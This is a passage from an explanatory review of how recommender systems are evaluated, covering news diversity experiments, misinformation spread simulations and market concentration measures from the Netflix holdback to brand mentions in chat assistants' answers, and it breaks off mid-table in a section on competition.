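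A test at Aftenposten, a large Norwegian newspaper, went a step further by changing what readers saw. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, describe how the paper randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to its usual ranking or to one in which personal relevance made up 20% of an article's score. The test ran for 34 days in the winter of 2023–24. The researchers used the Gini coefficient, an inequality measure that is 0 when every section gets the same amount:

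| Gini coefficient across sections | Usual ranking | Partly personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Articles shown | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Articles clicked | 0.552 | 0.542 |

Personalisation spread both exposure and clicks more evenly across sections, but clicks changed less than a third as much as exposure. Under both rankings, clicks at Aftenposten were spread more evenly across sections than the articles shown to readers, so readers don't always narrow what they are offered. The pattern in Park's app was the opposite.

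These figures pool all the readers in each group. As at Spotify, the range of what each reader saw could have narrowed while the group's range widened. Holzleitner and colleagues treat a more even spread as support for the newspaper's democratic mission, but their own ranking of sections casts doubt on this. Under personalisation, the politics section dropped out of the ten most shown and football entered. Local news from Oslo fell from third place to eighth, while the debate section rose from eighth to sixth. A liberal might welcome these changes. Someone who wants citizens to share a common agenda would probably regret the decline of politics and local news, even though the Gini coefficient improved.

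### Does normative diversity change readers?

*It Ain't Easy* reports an experiment that varied two of the features RADio measures. The researchers gave 715 people news about a proposed transgender law in the Netherlands. The articles used more or less activating language and included few, some or many alternative voices. They then measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome and of other groups, and political participation. The variations had "at best very small effects". The researchers tested people only once, so we can infer little about what a year of more diverse news would do.

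*When Recommender Systems Select Political News* describes a field experiment during state elections in Lower Saxony, Germany. Participants used a smartphone app that gathered articles from many outlets, identified the parties in them and chose recommendations with a diversity model. People who saw more news about small parties learned more about them but didn't vote differently. With only 143 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on votes.

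Under the participatory and deliberative models, a recommender should help people understand their choices, so knowledge is a better test of its success than a change of mind. A recommender that has no effect on votes hasn't necessarily failed, because someone who learns about a small party may have good reasons not to vote for it.

### Three objections

There is good reason to report exposure and reading separately, with equal sample sizes as in Park's audit, because critics can fairly object that diverse articles have no effect if nobody reads them. The Aftenposten result partly supports this objection, since clicks changed much less than exposure, though they did change. Readers in Lower Saxony also learned about parties that would otherwise have received less coverage. Exposure still matters because people can't click on an article they never see, and they may learn something from a headline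 without opening the article.

Exposure to opponents may also backfire. In the experiments by Piccardi's team on X, people who saw more posts expressing political hostility felt colder towards the other party. This is evidence against showing people their opponents' angriest posts, but not against showing them their opponents' arguments. An evaluator who measured only representation would give a feed of angry posts the same score as a feed of arguments. Measuring activation as well would distinguish between them, and the deliberative model requires both equal space and a calm tone. The Dutch experiment found no sign of a large backlash, at least in the short term.

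The objection that someone must choose which viewpoints count is harder to answer. A newspaper that gives parties equal space has to decide whether a party with 1% of the vote qualifies. If it gives equal space to every position on vaccines, it will promote false claims. The critical model has a similar difficulty, because conspiracy theorists are also a minority that says it isn't heard. Vrijenhoek's team says the model shouldn't promote conspiracy theories or hate speech, but someone still has to decide what counts as either.

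Designers who don't define diversity still end up choosing a model of it. Vrijenhoek's team says most current recommenders follow the liberal model "inadvertently", because their designers set out to match people's interests. The team would rather have editors, engineers and managers decide openly which feature to measure, what to compare it with and whether the divergence should be high or low. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) would include everyone the system affects in such decisions, even people who don't use it. The media organisations at the European workshop suggested focus groups with readers, especially those from marginalised groups, but admitted that these readers are often the hardest to reach.

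This seems a reasonable answer for a newspaper, because newspapers have always chosen whom to quote and their readers can switch to another paper. It is less convincing for a platform that supplies much of a country's news, because its choice of viewpoints would affect people who never agreed to it and have few alternatives. Such a platform could publish its scores under several models and let users choose between them, but few people use such controls, so the default would still determine what nearly everyone sees.

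## Measuring how knowledge and misinformation spread

A diversity score measures the variety of articles in a feed, not what people learn from them. Studies of "diffusion", the spread of information, can also miss what people learn, because the term may mean how many people an item reaches, how fast and by what path it travels, or whether people learn something true from it. Reach and speed don't show whether people believe an item, since a false rumour can reach a million people in an hour and convince almost none of them.

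### How a ranking changes a cascade

When people share a post and some of their followers share it again, the chain of shares is called a cascade. Suppose Ana posts a warning about her town's tap water. Her three followers see it, and one of them, Ben, shares it with two followers of his own, who don't pass it on. The post's reach is 5, because five different people besides Ana have seen it. Its depth is 2, because the furthest viewers are two steps from Ana.

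Now suppose the ranking also shows the post to Gus, who follows none of these people. Gus shares it with his four followers, and one of them shares it with two more. If each step takes an hour, the audience grows like this:

| Time since posting | Viewers without the boost | Viewers with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 10 |
| 3 hours | 5 | 12 |

The ranking added one viewer directly, but reach rose by seven and depth rose from 2 to 3. An evaluator who counted only direct recommendations would credit the ranking with one of the 12 views.

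Whether the boosted post travelled faster depends on the definition of speed. More people had seen it at every point in the table, but it took two hours to reach half of its final audience. The unboosted post took only one hour because its final audience was so small.

In a large network where audiences don't overlap, a short formula gives the average reach. If n people see a post directly and each viewer leads to R more viewers on average, with R below 1, the expected reach is:

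n + nR + nR² + … = n / (1 − R)

With 100 direct viewers and R = 0.5, the post reaches 200 people. If the ranking adds 50 direct viewers, the post reaches 300. If the ranking also shows every later share to more people, raising R to 0.6, the post reaches 375.

Li and Gao start from the widely reported finding that misinformation spreads faster and farther than true news. Larger cascades tend to be deeper, so differences in shape may reflect size. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size in 2021, most of the differences in shape disappeared.

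### Simulated infections

Outside researchers can't switch a whole platform to another algorithm to see how far a rumour would spread, so they often use simulations. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) created a network of 200 artificial users, including some bots and influencers, who followed simple rules for posting and sharing. At the start, 10% of the news items were fake. The researchers ran the network for 600 steps with each of five recommenders and repeated the experiment five times.

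They borrowed their main measure from epidemiology. A user becomes "exposed" when a fake item appears in their feed and "infected" when they engage with one. The researchers also measured over-recommendation, which is the fake share of recommendations minus the fake share of all content:

| Recommender | What it favours | Average infection rate | Over-recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
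| Content-based | Topics the user prefers | 26.3% | −1.2 |
| Item-based | Items similar to those the user engaged with | 26.7% | −1.8 |
| User-based | Items that similar users engaged with | 39.8% | +0.7 |
| Random | Nothing | 40.5% | +0.2 |
| Popularity | Items with the most recent engagement | 47.6% | +5.8 |

The popularity recommender did poorly partly because each fake item starts with an engagement score of 1.5 and each real item with 1.0, so ranking by engagement favours fake items from the start. Jakobsen and colleagues had little research to guide their settings and based the shares of bots, influencers and fake news on their own impressions of social media. The good result for the item-based recommender is more surprising and conflicts with an earlier study by Pathak and colleagues, in which recommenders of this type tended to spread more misinformation.

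This simulation counts users as infected when they engage with a fake item, whether or not they believe it. That measure would include a real user who replies to a false story to mock it and miss one who silently believes it. Simulated users can also recover after 40 steps without anyone correcting them, whereas a real person may believe a false story for years. The infection rates therefore compare how often the recommenders lead users to engage with fake items, but they don't measure how many people end up misinformed.

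### The step that adds up the scores

Li and Gao compared versions of one algorithm that differed in a single step. They argue that X helps unreliable sources by adding up its weighted predictions of engagement, because many expected likes and reposts can then make up for a lack of expected replies. They treat likes and reposts as instant reactions, and replies and quote posts as thoughtful ones. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies averaged 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility sources.

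Their remedy is a "gate" that lowers a post's total score when its expected replies and quotes fall below a threshold:

gated score = total score × 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − θ)/c))

Here s is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and c sets how sharply the gate closes. Two hypothetical posts, A and B, each have a total score of 0.97. Replies and quotes contribute 0.27 to A's score and 0.81 to B's. With θ = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the gate lowers A's score to 0.23 and B's to 0.80.

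To test the gate, Li and Gao rebuilt a smaller version of X's 2023 ranking model and trained it on tweets about the 2024 US election. They then simulated the spread of 2,500 tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 2,500 linking to mainstream news. With θ = 1, the low-credibility tweets' share of exposure fell by 5.0%, and with θ = 2 it fell by 8.1%. Changing the weights worked less well. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74.3% helped low-credibility tweets, and none achieved 80% of the gate's effect. X's later cut in the reply weight made no significant difference.

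Li and Gao's simulation can't answer the question in the paper's title, why misinformation propagates faster, because it spreads every tweet's exposure over 24 hours by the same rule. It can measure how much exposure a tweet gets, but not whether false tweets travel faster than true ones. In X's real data, low-credibility tweets averaged about a third as many views as high-credibility tweets. The advantage Li and Gao identify is that low-credibility tweets get more exposure without the gate than the same tweets would get with it.

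A source's credibility does not determine whether each of its claims is true. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. They found the same result with 851 tweets that had Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks. Nearly all of these notes rated the tweet misleading. The gate therefore demotes tweets with a pattern of engagement that is more common among unreliable sources, but it would be a poor way to detect falsehoods.

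Replies are also a doubtful sign of thought, since X's former head of product blamed the reply predictor for ragebait. A gate that rewards expected replies could reduce exposure to unreliable sources but increase exposure to ragebait.

### Popular posts and mixed feeds

A post's reach can depend almost entirely on the ranking, even when no post is better than any other. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 users for 60 days with seven ranking rules. The users chose at random which post in their feed to react to. When the feed ranked all recent posts by popularity, fewer than 2% of posts appeared in anyone's feed, compared with 38% when it showed the newest first. After ten hours, the number of reactions a post had received almost perfectly predicted its later exposure, with a correlation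 of 0.98.

In a simulation by Morini and colleagues, recommendations based on similar users put 99.7% of posts in at least one feed. Reactions in the simulation were random, so no posts stayed popular for the recommender to promote. The researchers warn that the result may not hold on a real platform, where people's tastes overlap and some posts are popular for good reason.

Another test used a feed that took 60% of its posts from followed accounts and ranked posts by popularity. Compared with a chronological version, this feed gave the best-connected users about 10,000 more views per author, but only about 75 more viewers. Most of the extra views came from people who would have seen the author's posts anyway. Reporting views instead of distinct viewers would therefore greatly exaggerate how much further these authors' posts had spread. The effect was in the same direction but weaker in a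 network where everyone had a similar number of connections.

Most feeds mix posts from followed accounts with algorithmic recommendations. *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (Wang and Chang, 2026) models how the mixture affects the range of topics people share. Suppose a user's friends post equally about health and education, while the algorithm has learned that she likes news about defence. Without the algorithm, the entropy of her feed is 1. If the algorithm supplies a third of the feed, the three topics have equal shares and entropy rises to 1.58. If it supplies everything, she sees only defence and entropy falls to 0.

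In Wang and Chang's simulation, which used 21 topics, the diversity of what people shared was highest when the algorithm supplied about 12% of the feed. The gain was small, from 0.57 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the algorithm supplied more than about 35%, diversity was lower than with no algorithm, and at 100% it was 0.36. When users shared more, this threshold rose to as much as 52%.

Wang and Chang then fitted the model to data from 18,076 Twitter users who retweeted members of Congress between 2014 and 2018. They estimated that the algorithm's share rose from zero before 2016, when Twitter introduced its ranked timeline, to about 50% in 2018. But they inferred this from the topics people retweeted, without seeing anyone's feed. A presidential election also took place in 2016, and average retweets per user rose from 13 in 2014 to 43 in 2018. Wang and Chang acknowledge that they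 can't separate these changes from the effect of the algorithm. Their model also assumes that people don't choose whom to follow by topic, so 12% shouldn't be a target for a real platform.

### Searching the scientific literature

Researchers can get caught in a similar loop when they search for papers. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (Dunivin and Smaldino, 2025) compares them to ants, which follow the strongest scent trail and strengthen it as they walk. Biologists call this indirect coordination through traces "stigmergy". In academic search, the traces are citations. Services like Google Scholar tend to put highly cited papers near the top, where more people find and cite them.

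Suppose two equally useful papers have 12 and 10 citations, and a search engine always lists the more cited one first. If 70% of the next 100 authors cite whichever paper comes first and the rest cite the other, the totals become 82 and 40. A reader who sees these numbers would probably conclude that the first paper is much better.

Dunivin and Smaldino accept that some concentration is useful, because scientists need common references and a highly cited paper may well be good. They want to temper the inequality, and they make several proposals:

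- Let researchers set the weights of popularity, recency and relevance for each search.
- Add random noise to the ranking, so that a small lead in citations doesn't always put the same paper first.
- Offer a search that favours papers of middling popularity.
- Use language models to find papers by meaning instead of keywords, and to turn a request such as "less popular" into search settings.

If noise put the less cited paper first in 40% of searches, the totals in the example would be 66 and 56. But when the two papers aren't equally good, some people will find the worse one at the top. Adjustable weights avoid this problem, but Dunivin and Smaldino expect most users to ignore them. If only a few enthusiasts use them, they may find better papers while citations overall stay about as concentrated.

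The paper argues for these proposals but doesn't test them. An evaluator could randomly assign researchers to different rankings and ask experts to judge how useful the recommended papers are, without telling them which ranking recommended each one. Counting citations wouldn't be enough, because the ranking itself affects them.

### Testing what people learned

Reach is a poor measure of knowledge because many viewers already know what a post tells them, and others scroll past or don't believe it. In this invented example, the post with a fifth of the reach teaches more than twice as many people:

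| Post | Reach | Didn't already know | Of those, learned it | People who learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's comment on a new law | 10,000 | 20% | 10% | 200 |
| Tenants' guide to the same law | 2,000 | 80% | 30% | 480 |

A platform's logs contain only the first column of numbers. To fill in the rest, an evaluator has to ask people questions.

Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, ran an experiment with 3,395 people in France and Germany. They asked each person to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications on, and randomly assigned whether those accounts covered news or subjects such as cooking or film. Everyone answered questions before and after, and the second survey included questions about events that had happened since the first.

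| What they measured | How they measured it | Effect of following news |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of current affairs | Multiple-choice quiz | 0.12 more correct answers |
| Awareness of true stories | "Had you ever read or heard this?" | 0.14 more stories |
| Awareness of false stories | The same question | No significant change |
| Belief accuracy | Belief in true stories minus belief in false ones | 0.70 points higher |
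| Feeling informed | People's own rating | No significant change |

The effects were small, roughly one extra correct answer for every eight people. But participants added only two accounts to the others they followed, and they did not have to read the posts. Because memory is unreliable, the researchers also asked about an invented story about a system for monitoring Brazil's forests. About 14% of people said they had heard of it, and the researchers adjusted the awareness results accordingly.

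People's beliefs became more accurate because they believed more true stories, not because they rejected more false ones. An evaluator who tracked only misinformation would have missed this improvement. However, the test of false beliefs was weaker because Altay and colleagues couldn't find new false stories from those two weeks and had to use older ones.

The experiment changed which accounts people followed but not the ranking. Notifications may have caused much of the effect, since people who followed the accounts without turning on notifications showed no significant gains. Those people may also have been less interested to begin with.

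Changing a feed in a way that reduces exposure to misinformation can also reduce knowledge. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about the news at the end. Measuring only their exposure to untrustworthy sources would have missed this harm. The same collaboration switched some users to a chronological feed, and Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's public affairs school, reports no significant change in those users' political knowledge.

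*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) tested how rankings affect the accuracy of beliefs. About 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 995 others saw three posts per topic, chosen by one of five rules that used those votes. Three of the topics were predictions that nobody could yet check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Participants rated how likely each outcome was, from 0 to 100, before and after reading. The researchers later scored each rating by its squared distance from the truth. July 2023 did set the record, so the correct rating was 100, and someone who moved from 40 to 55 cut their error from 60² = 3,600 to 45² = 2,025.

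University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* tested "intelligence-based ranking", which showed people posts that the other political side had upvoted and their own side had mostly passed over. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each condition and compared how their errors had changed. Intelligence-based ranking did better than personalised engagement ranking, which showed the posts most upvoted by people's own side, in 72% of comparisons. It did better in only 25% of comparisons with a simpler engagement ranking, which showed everyone the posts with the most votes of any kind. The paper overstates the result by reporting that the new ranking beat engagement-based ranking without mentioning that it lost to one of the two versions.

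These percentages don't show how likely the result is to recur with new participants, because all the groups for a given rule came from the same 200 or so people. Three predictions are also too few to show which ranking works best in general, especially since the effects varied widely by topic.

People rated the personalised engagement feed the most insightful of the five, but Burton and colleagues report that it led to the least accurate beliefs, though their figures suggest that the random feed may have done about as badly. Dreston and Neubaum (2025), in *Navigating Social Media News Use*, similarly describe earlier research in which social media use makes people feel more knowledgeable without increasing what they know. In the experiment by Altay's team, by contrast, people learned more without feeling better informed. A platform that asks users whether they feel informed could therefore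 record an improvement when they have learned nothing, or miss a real improvement in what they know.

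## Measuring market concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few items or suppliers take most of the exposure or sales. To measure it, an evaluator needs the shares of all items or suppliers. Measures of reach don't show concentration because they describe one item at a time.

### Four measures

Suppose a shop's five products have 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its sales. An evaluator could describe these sales in four ways:

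- Catalogue coverage is the share of the products on offer that sell at all, which here is 100%.
- Top-k share is the combined share of the k best-selling products. The top-two share here is 70%.
- The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares: 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.285.
- The Gini coefficient, which the Aftenposten test used to compare newspaper sections, ranges from 0 when all products sell equally well to nearly 1 when one product out of many has all the sales.

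To calculate the Gini coefficient, the evaluator sorts the n shares from smallest to largest and multiplies each by its position:

G = 2(1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ)/n − (n + 1)/n

For the five products, this gives 2 × 3.9/5 − 6/5, or 0.36.

The HHI is also the chance that two sales picked at random are of the same product, in this case 28.5%. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives 3.5, so the shop's sales are about as concentrated as those of a shop with three or four equally popular products. Economists often square percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.285 into 2,850.

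Now suppose the shop adds five products and nobody buys them:

| Measure | Five products | Ten products, five unsold |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Top-two share | 70% | 70% |
| HHI | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.68 |

Customers are buying what they bought before, so the HHI and the top-two share stay the same. Coverage halves and the Gini coefficient nearly doubles because both include the unsold products.

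The HHI works well for checking whether a few products dominate, but it reveals almost nothing about obscure ones, because squaring a small share makes it tiny. A song with 0.01% of all plays adds only 0.00000001 to the HHI.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal sales are across the whole catalogue, but not how many products share those sales. It is 0.8 if two products out of ten split all the sales equally, and also 0.8 if 200 out of 1,000 do. The HHI is 0.5 in the small market and 0.005 in the large one.

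Coverage measures how many products sell at all, but a product that sells once counts as much as a bestseller. Top-k share is the easiest measure to explain, but it ignores how sales are divided among the top k products and among the rest.

The Gini coefficient can also mislead when a catalogue grows. If users upload a million songs that nobody plays, the coefficient rises even though no artist has lost a listener. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) notes that recommender systems produce distributions more unequal than the typical distribution of wealth within a country. Catalogues full of items that hardly anyone chooses may explain part of this inequality.

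### Recommendations, sales and suppliers

A recommender can spread its recommendations widely while sales stay concentrated, and many products can belong to few companies. An evaluator therefore has to calculate concentration separately for recommendations, sales and suppliers. In this invented example, two companies, Ash and Birch, supply the shop's original five products:

| Product | Supplier | Share of recommendations | Share of sales |
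|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | Birch | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | Ash | 20% | 15% |
| 4 | Birch | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | Ash | 10% | 5% |
| HHI by product | | 0.225 | 0.285 |
| HHI by supplier | | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Recommendations are spread more evenly across products than sales are, perhaps because customers also find the bestsellers through search or advertising. But Ash gets 60% of both recommendations and sales, and Birch gets 40%. If the shop had previously recommended only products 1 and 2, in a ratio of 60 to 40, the new recommender would have added three products without changing either company's share of recommendations.

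As with diversity, results for individual customers and for all customers together can differ, so *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) calculates separate Gini coefficients for the two. The individual and overall coefficients moved in opposite directions in one of the best-known models of recommenders.

### Hits or niches?

In his 2006 book *The Long Tail*, Chris Anderson predicted that recommenders would mainly help people move from familiar hits to unfamiliar niche products. For example, a recommender might find the few customers who would love an obscure film. Other researchers suspected that because recommenders learn from past sales, they would make hits even bigger.

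Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, which appeared in its final form in 2009, showed how the second outcome could happen. Their simplest model has two products, white and black, and a series of similar customers who each buy one. Without recommendations, a customer buys white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the suggestion with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore:

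- p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead
- p(1 − r) if white is behind

If p is 0.7 and r is 0.5, these chances are 85% and 35%, and white's share of sales eventually settles at one of them. Early luck affects which one, because the recommender reinforces whichever product gets ahead. White ends up with 85% of sales about 73% of the time and 35% otherwise. The second outcome is slightly less concentrated than the 70/30 split without recommendations, but the average Gini coefficient rises from 0.20 to about 0.30.

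Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products, with more realistic recommenders. Customers knew about only some of the products at first. A recommendation made a customer aware of another product and temporarily more likely to choose it.

| What customers saw | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 |
| What similar customers bought, with popular products marked down | 0.74 |
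| What similar customers bought most | 0.81 |
| A list of the five bestsellers | 0.85 |

Giving popular products less weight wasn't enough to prevent an increase in concentration, because the recommender still relied on past sales and couldn't suggest products that hardly anyone had bought. The recommender did broaden what individuals bought, from an average of 1.67 different products to 1.83, but customers tended to discover the same ones.

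The measured effect on concentration also depends on the baseline. Both personalised recommenders made sales more concentrated than they were with no recommendations, but less concentrated than when everyone saw a bestseller list. Compared with bestseller lists, recommenders therefore helped niche products.

### Testing the theory in a shop

Lee and Hosanagar tested the theory with real shoppers in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017; final version 2019). Over two weeks in August 2013, a large retailer ran an experiment on its Canadian website with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About a tenth of users saw a panel of items also viewed by people who had viewed the same product. Another tenth saw items also bought by people who had bought the product, and everyone else saw no recommendations.

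Both kinds of recommendation made product views and sales more concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The effect was stronger when the recommendations were based on purchases. But individual shoppers did not view or buy a narrower range of products.

Users without recommendations bought 10,910 different products, while those with purchase-based recommendations bought only 2,825. Comparing these coverage figures directly would greatly exaggerate the effect, because the group without recommendations was more than six times as large, and larger groups usually buy a wider range of products. Lee and Hosanagar corrected for this by repeatedly drawing smaller random samples from the larger group, much as Park did when comparing news recommendations with clicks.

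Niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, but popular products gained even more. Suppose sales of a niche product rise from 100 to 110 while sales of a hit rise from 1,000 to 1,300. The niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8% even though it sells more, so measures based only on shares would not show its gain.

The experiment was short and tested two versions of one type of algorithm, so it couldn't settle the dispute. Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, describe a cigar retailer whose interactive recommender shifted purchases towards niche products. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two experiments by Matt and colleagues with music shoppers. Compared with no recommendations, recommendations based on similar customers made sales more diverse in the first experiment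 but less diverse in the second, where random recommendations made them more diverse.

The choice of algorithm also affects market concentration when a recommender is retrained repeatedly. In simulations for *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), one algorithm increased purchases of niche items while another directed demand almost entirely to the most popular ones.

### The Netflix holdback

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied what happens when a company improves its existing recommender. Their experiment covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025.

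The experiment was a holdback, in which a control group kept the recommender as it stood at the start while the other group got every improvement that Netflix released during the 60 days. These included changes to the models, their training data and the weight given to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings. Netflix had tested each change separately, but the holdback measured their combined effect. None of the changes deliberately favoured or penalised titles for their popularity.

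Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations and plays became less concentrated while engagement rose:

| Outcome | Change compared with the old recommender |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

These changes are relative, so a 5.7% fall would lower an HHI of 0.0100 to 0.0094. That is equivalent to increasing the number of equally popular titles recommended by about 6%. For plays, the equivalent increase is only about 1.2%. Plays need not change as much as recommendations, because subscribers can search for a hit that the recommender no longer shows them or continue a series they have already started.

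The fall in HHI shows that the biggest titles lost share, but not which titles gained it. Aridor and colleagues therefore grouped titles by number of plays into "superstars" (the top 5%), a "middle tail" (the next 45%) and a "long tail" (the bottom 50%). Recommendations and plays shifted from the superstars to the middle tail, with little change in the long tail. This result doesn't fit either side of the old dispute very well, and it conflicts with a theory that the internet would help both hits and niche products at the expense of those in between.

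More varied recommendations could have been worse, so the researchers also checked whether people liked what they played. Users watched 1.3% more titles for a substantial time on the first day and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. They gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of the titles they were asked to rate, perhaps because they were trying titles they would otherwise have skipped. But the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings did not measurably change. On average, the titles people played seem to have suited them about as well as before.

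### Why the middle gained

Aridor and colleagues explain the result with a model of three titles: a superstar, a middle-tail title and a long-tail title. Each user likes one of them best, and the recommender estimates which. If it lacks a clear enough signal, it recommends the superstar, which is a simple form of popularity bias.

Suppose there are 100 users. Before an improvement, the recommender recognises half of the people who prefer the middle-tail title and a tenth of those who prefer the long-tail title. The improvement raises both rates by ten percentage points:

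| Title | Users who like it best | Recommended to, before | Recommended to, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar | 60 | 84 | 80 |
| Middle tail | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| Long tail | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The middle-tail title gains three recommendations and the long-tail title gains one, because more people like the middle-tail title best. In practice, the recommender may also improve less in accuracy for the long tail, because it has little data on titles that few people have watched.

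The model also explains why engagement can rise as concentration falls. Some users would rather watch nothing than the superstar, but will watch the middle-tail title if they see it recommended. Others switch from the superstar to something they like better, which reduces concentration without adding a play.

The model assumes that the middle tail gains most, so it isn't independent evidence for that claim. In an appendix, the researchers justify the assumption by modelling a recommender that has less data on less popular titles. Even in that model, the middle tail gains most only over a middle range of recommender quality. Early improvements mostly help match people with superstars, and improvements to an already extremely good recommender mostly help the long tail.

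### What the Netflix result leaves open

The control group already had a very good recommender, which Netflix had been improving for about two decades, so the experiment can't show how Netflix's recommender compares with having no recommendations. Suppose that introducing a recommender raises the HHI of plays from 0.010 to 0.013 and later improvements reduce it to 0.012. This history would fit both Lee and Hosanagar's result and the Netflix result, but plays would still be more concentrated than before the recommender existed.

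All six authors worked at Netflix during the project, and the company has an interest in showing that better recommendations benefit more than a few hit titles. The experiment is too large to dismiss for that reason, but outsiders can't repeat it without Netflix's cooperation, and they can't tell which of the bundled changes reduced concentration.

Aridor and colleagues measured concentration among titles, not among the studios that make them. If most of the middle-tail titles that gained plays came from the same studios as the superstar titles, concentration among studios might hardly have changed. Even a measured change in studio concentration wouldn't show whether buyers or rivals were better off.

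The result may also not apply to shops. Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar film, while someone buying a washing machine has more reason to choose a familiar brand. The researchers expect similar results for services such as music streaming, if the recommender is already good at matching people with hits and has enough data on moderately popular items.

### Brands in chat assistants' answers

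People can now ask a chat assistant which product to buy, and its answer may name only a few brands. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) measured how evenly assistants distribute these mentions. The study covered ten brands in each of five industries. Żatuchin put 250 questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro, asking each assistant every question five times in February 2026 and five times in September.

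For each question, Żatuchin calculated the proportion of answers that named a brand. If 12 out of 15 answers named Stripe, its inclusion rate was 80%. A brand's score was its average inclusion rate over the 50 questions about its industry. In this table of the February results, the last column gives the three largest brands' share of the ten brands' combined size, based mostly on revenue:

| Industry | Gini coefficient of brands' scores | Top three's share of scores | Top three's share by size |
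|---|---|---|---|
| Business software | 0.19 | 43% | 94% |
| Consulting | 0.23 | 42% | 60% |
| Health technology | 0.33 | 54% | 84% |
| Fintech | 0.34 | 52% | 78% |
| E-commerce | 0.42 | 61% | 97% |

The average Gini coefficient was 0.30. The HHI, which can be no lower than 0.1 for ten brands, ranged from 0.113 for business software to 0.176 for e-commerce. In September, the average Gini coefficient was almost the same, and each industry still had the same leading brand.

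In every industry, the assistants' mentions were less concentrated than the brands' sizes. Salesforce had 85% of the sampled software brands' revenue, but the assistants more often named HubSpot, which had less than a tenth of Salesforce's revenue. This doesn't mean that assistants will make sales more even, because an answer can name five brands while a customer may buy from only one. The scores also give a brand that an assistant mentions last the same credit as one it strongly recommends.

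Averages over 50 questions also hide how repetitive the answers to one question can be. For 204 of the 250 questions, at least one of the sampled brands appeared in 80% or more of the answers. An industry can therefore have a low Gini coefficient even if nearly everyone who asks a particular question gets the same brands from the assistants, as long as those brands differ between questions.

The choice of brands limits these results more than the number of answers does. For each industry, Żatuchin chose ten brands, made up of market leaders and some regional challengers with a Nordic or Baltic presence, rather than drawing them at random. For 19 questions in February, every sampled brand appeared in fewer than half of the answers. When a language model checked those answers for any brand, the most frequently named one was outside the sample for 18 of the 19 questions. For example, every answer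 about quick grocery delivery named Instacart, which wasn't in the sample. In such cases, the scores can look evenly spread because they leave out the dominant brand.

The wording of the questions could also affect the results. The research team wrote them, and 55 named at least one sampled brand. Excluding the 50 comparison questions, which contained most of these names, raised the average Gini coefficient from 0.30 to 0.33.

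Even counting the brands was difficult. An earlier version of the study searched for the letters "ey" and so counted a mention of the consulting firm EY whenever an answer contained a word such as "they" or "key". Correcting this reduced the number of answers counted as naming EY from 2,912 to 437, and EY was no longer the leading consulting brand.

Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, but is careful about the study's limits. The study did not observe any customers, so it measures how concentrated recommendations are, not how concentrated sales are. To find out whether assistants change market shares, researchers could randomly give shoppers access to different assistants or none and compare what they buy.

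## Measuring effects on competition, prices and new supply

Even if an experiment showed that chat assistants had raised one brand's market share, shoppers might be better off, because the brand may be better. Competition authorities nevertheless rely heavily on shares. In *Special Issue*, their introduction to a collection on measuring digital competition, Schrepel and Auer (2026) note that a share above a threshold can make a firm legally dominant. A concentration index such as the HHI can determine whether a merger is reviewed more closely.

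Suppose two coffee machines, A and B, split a market evenly until a recommender starts to favour A. In this invented example, A's share rises to 80% for one of two reasons:

| | Before | After, if A suits buyers better | After, if A is only better known |
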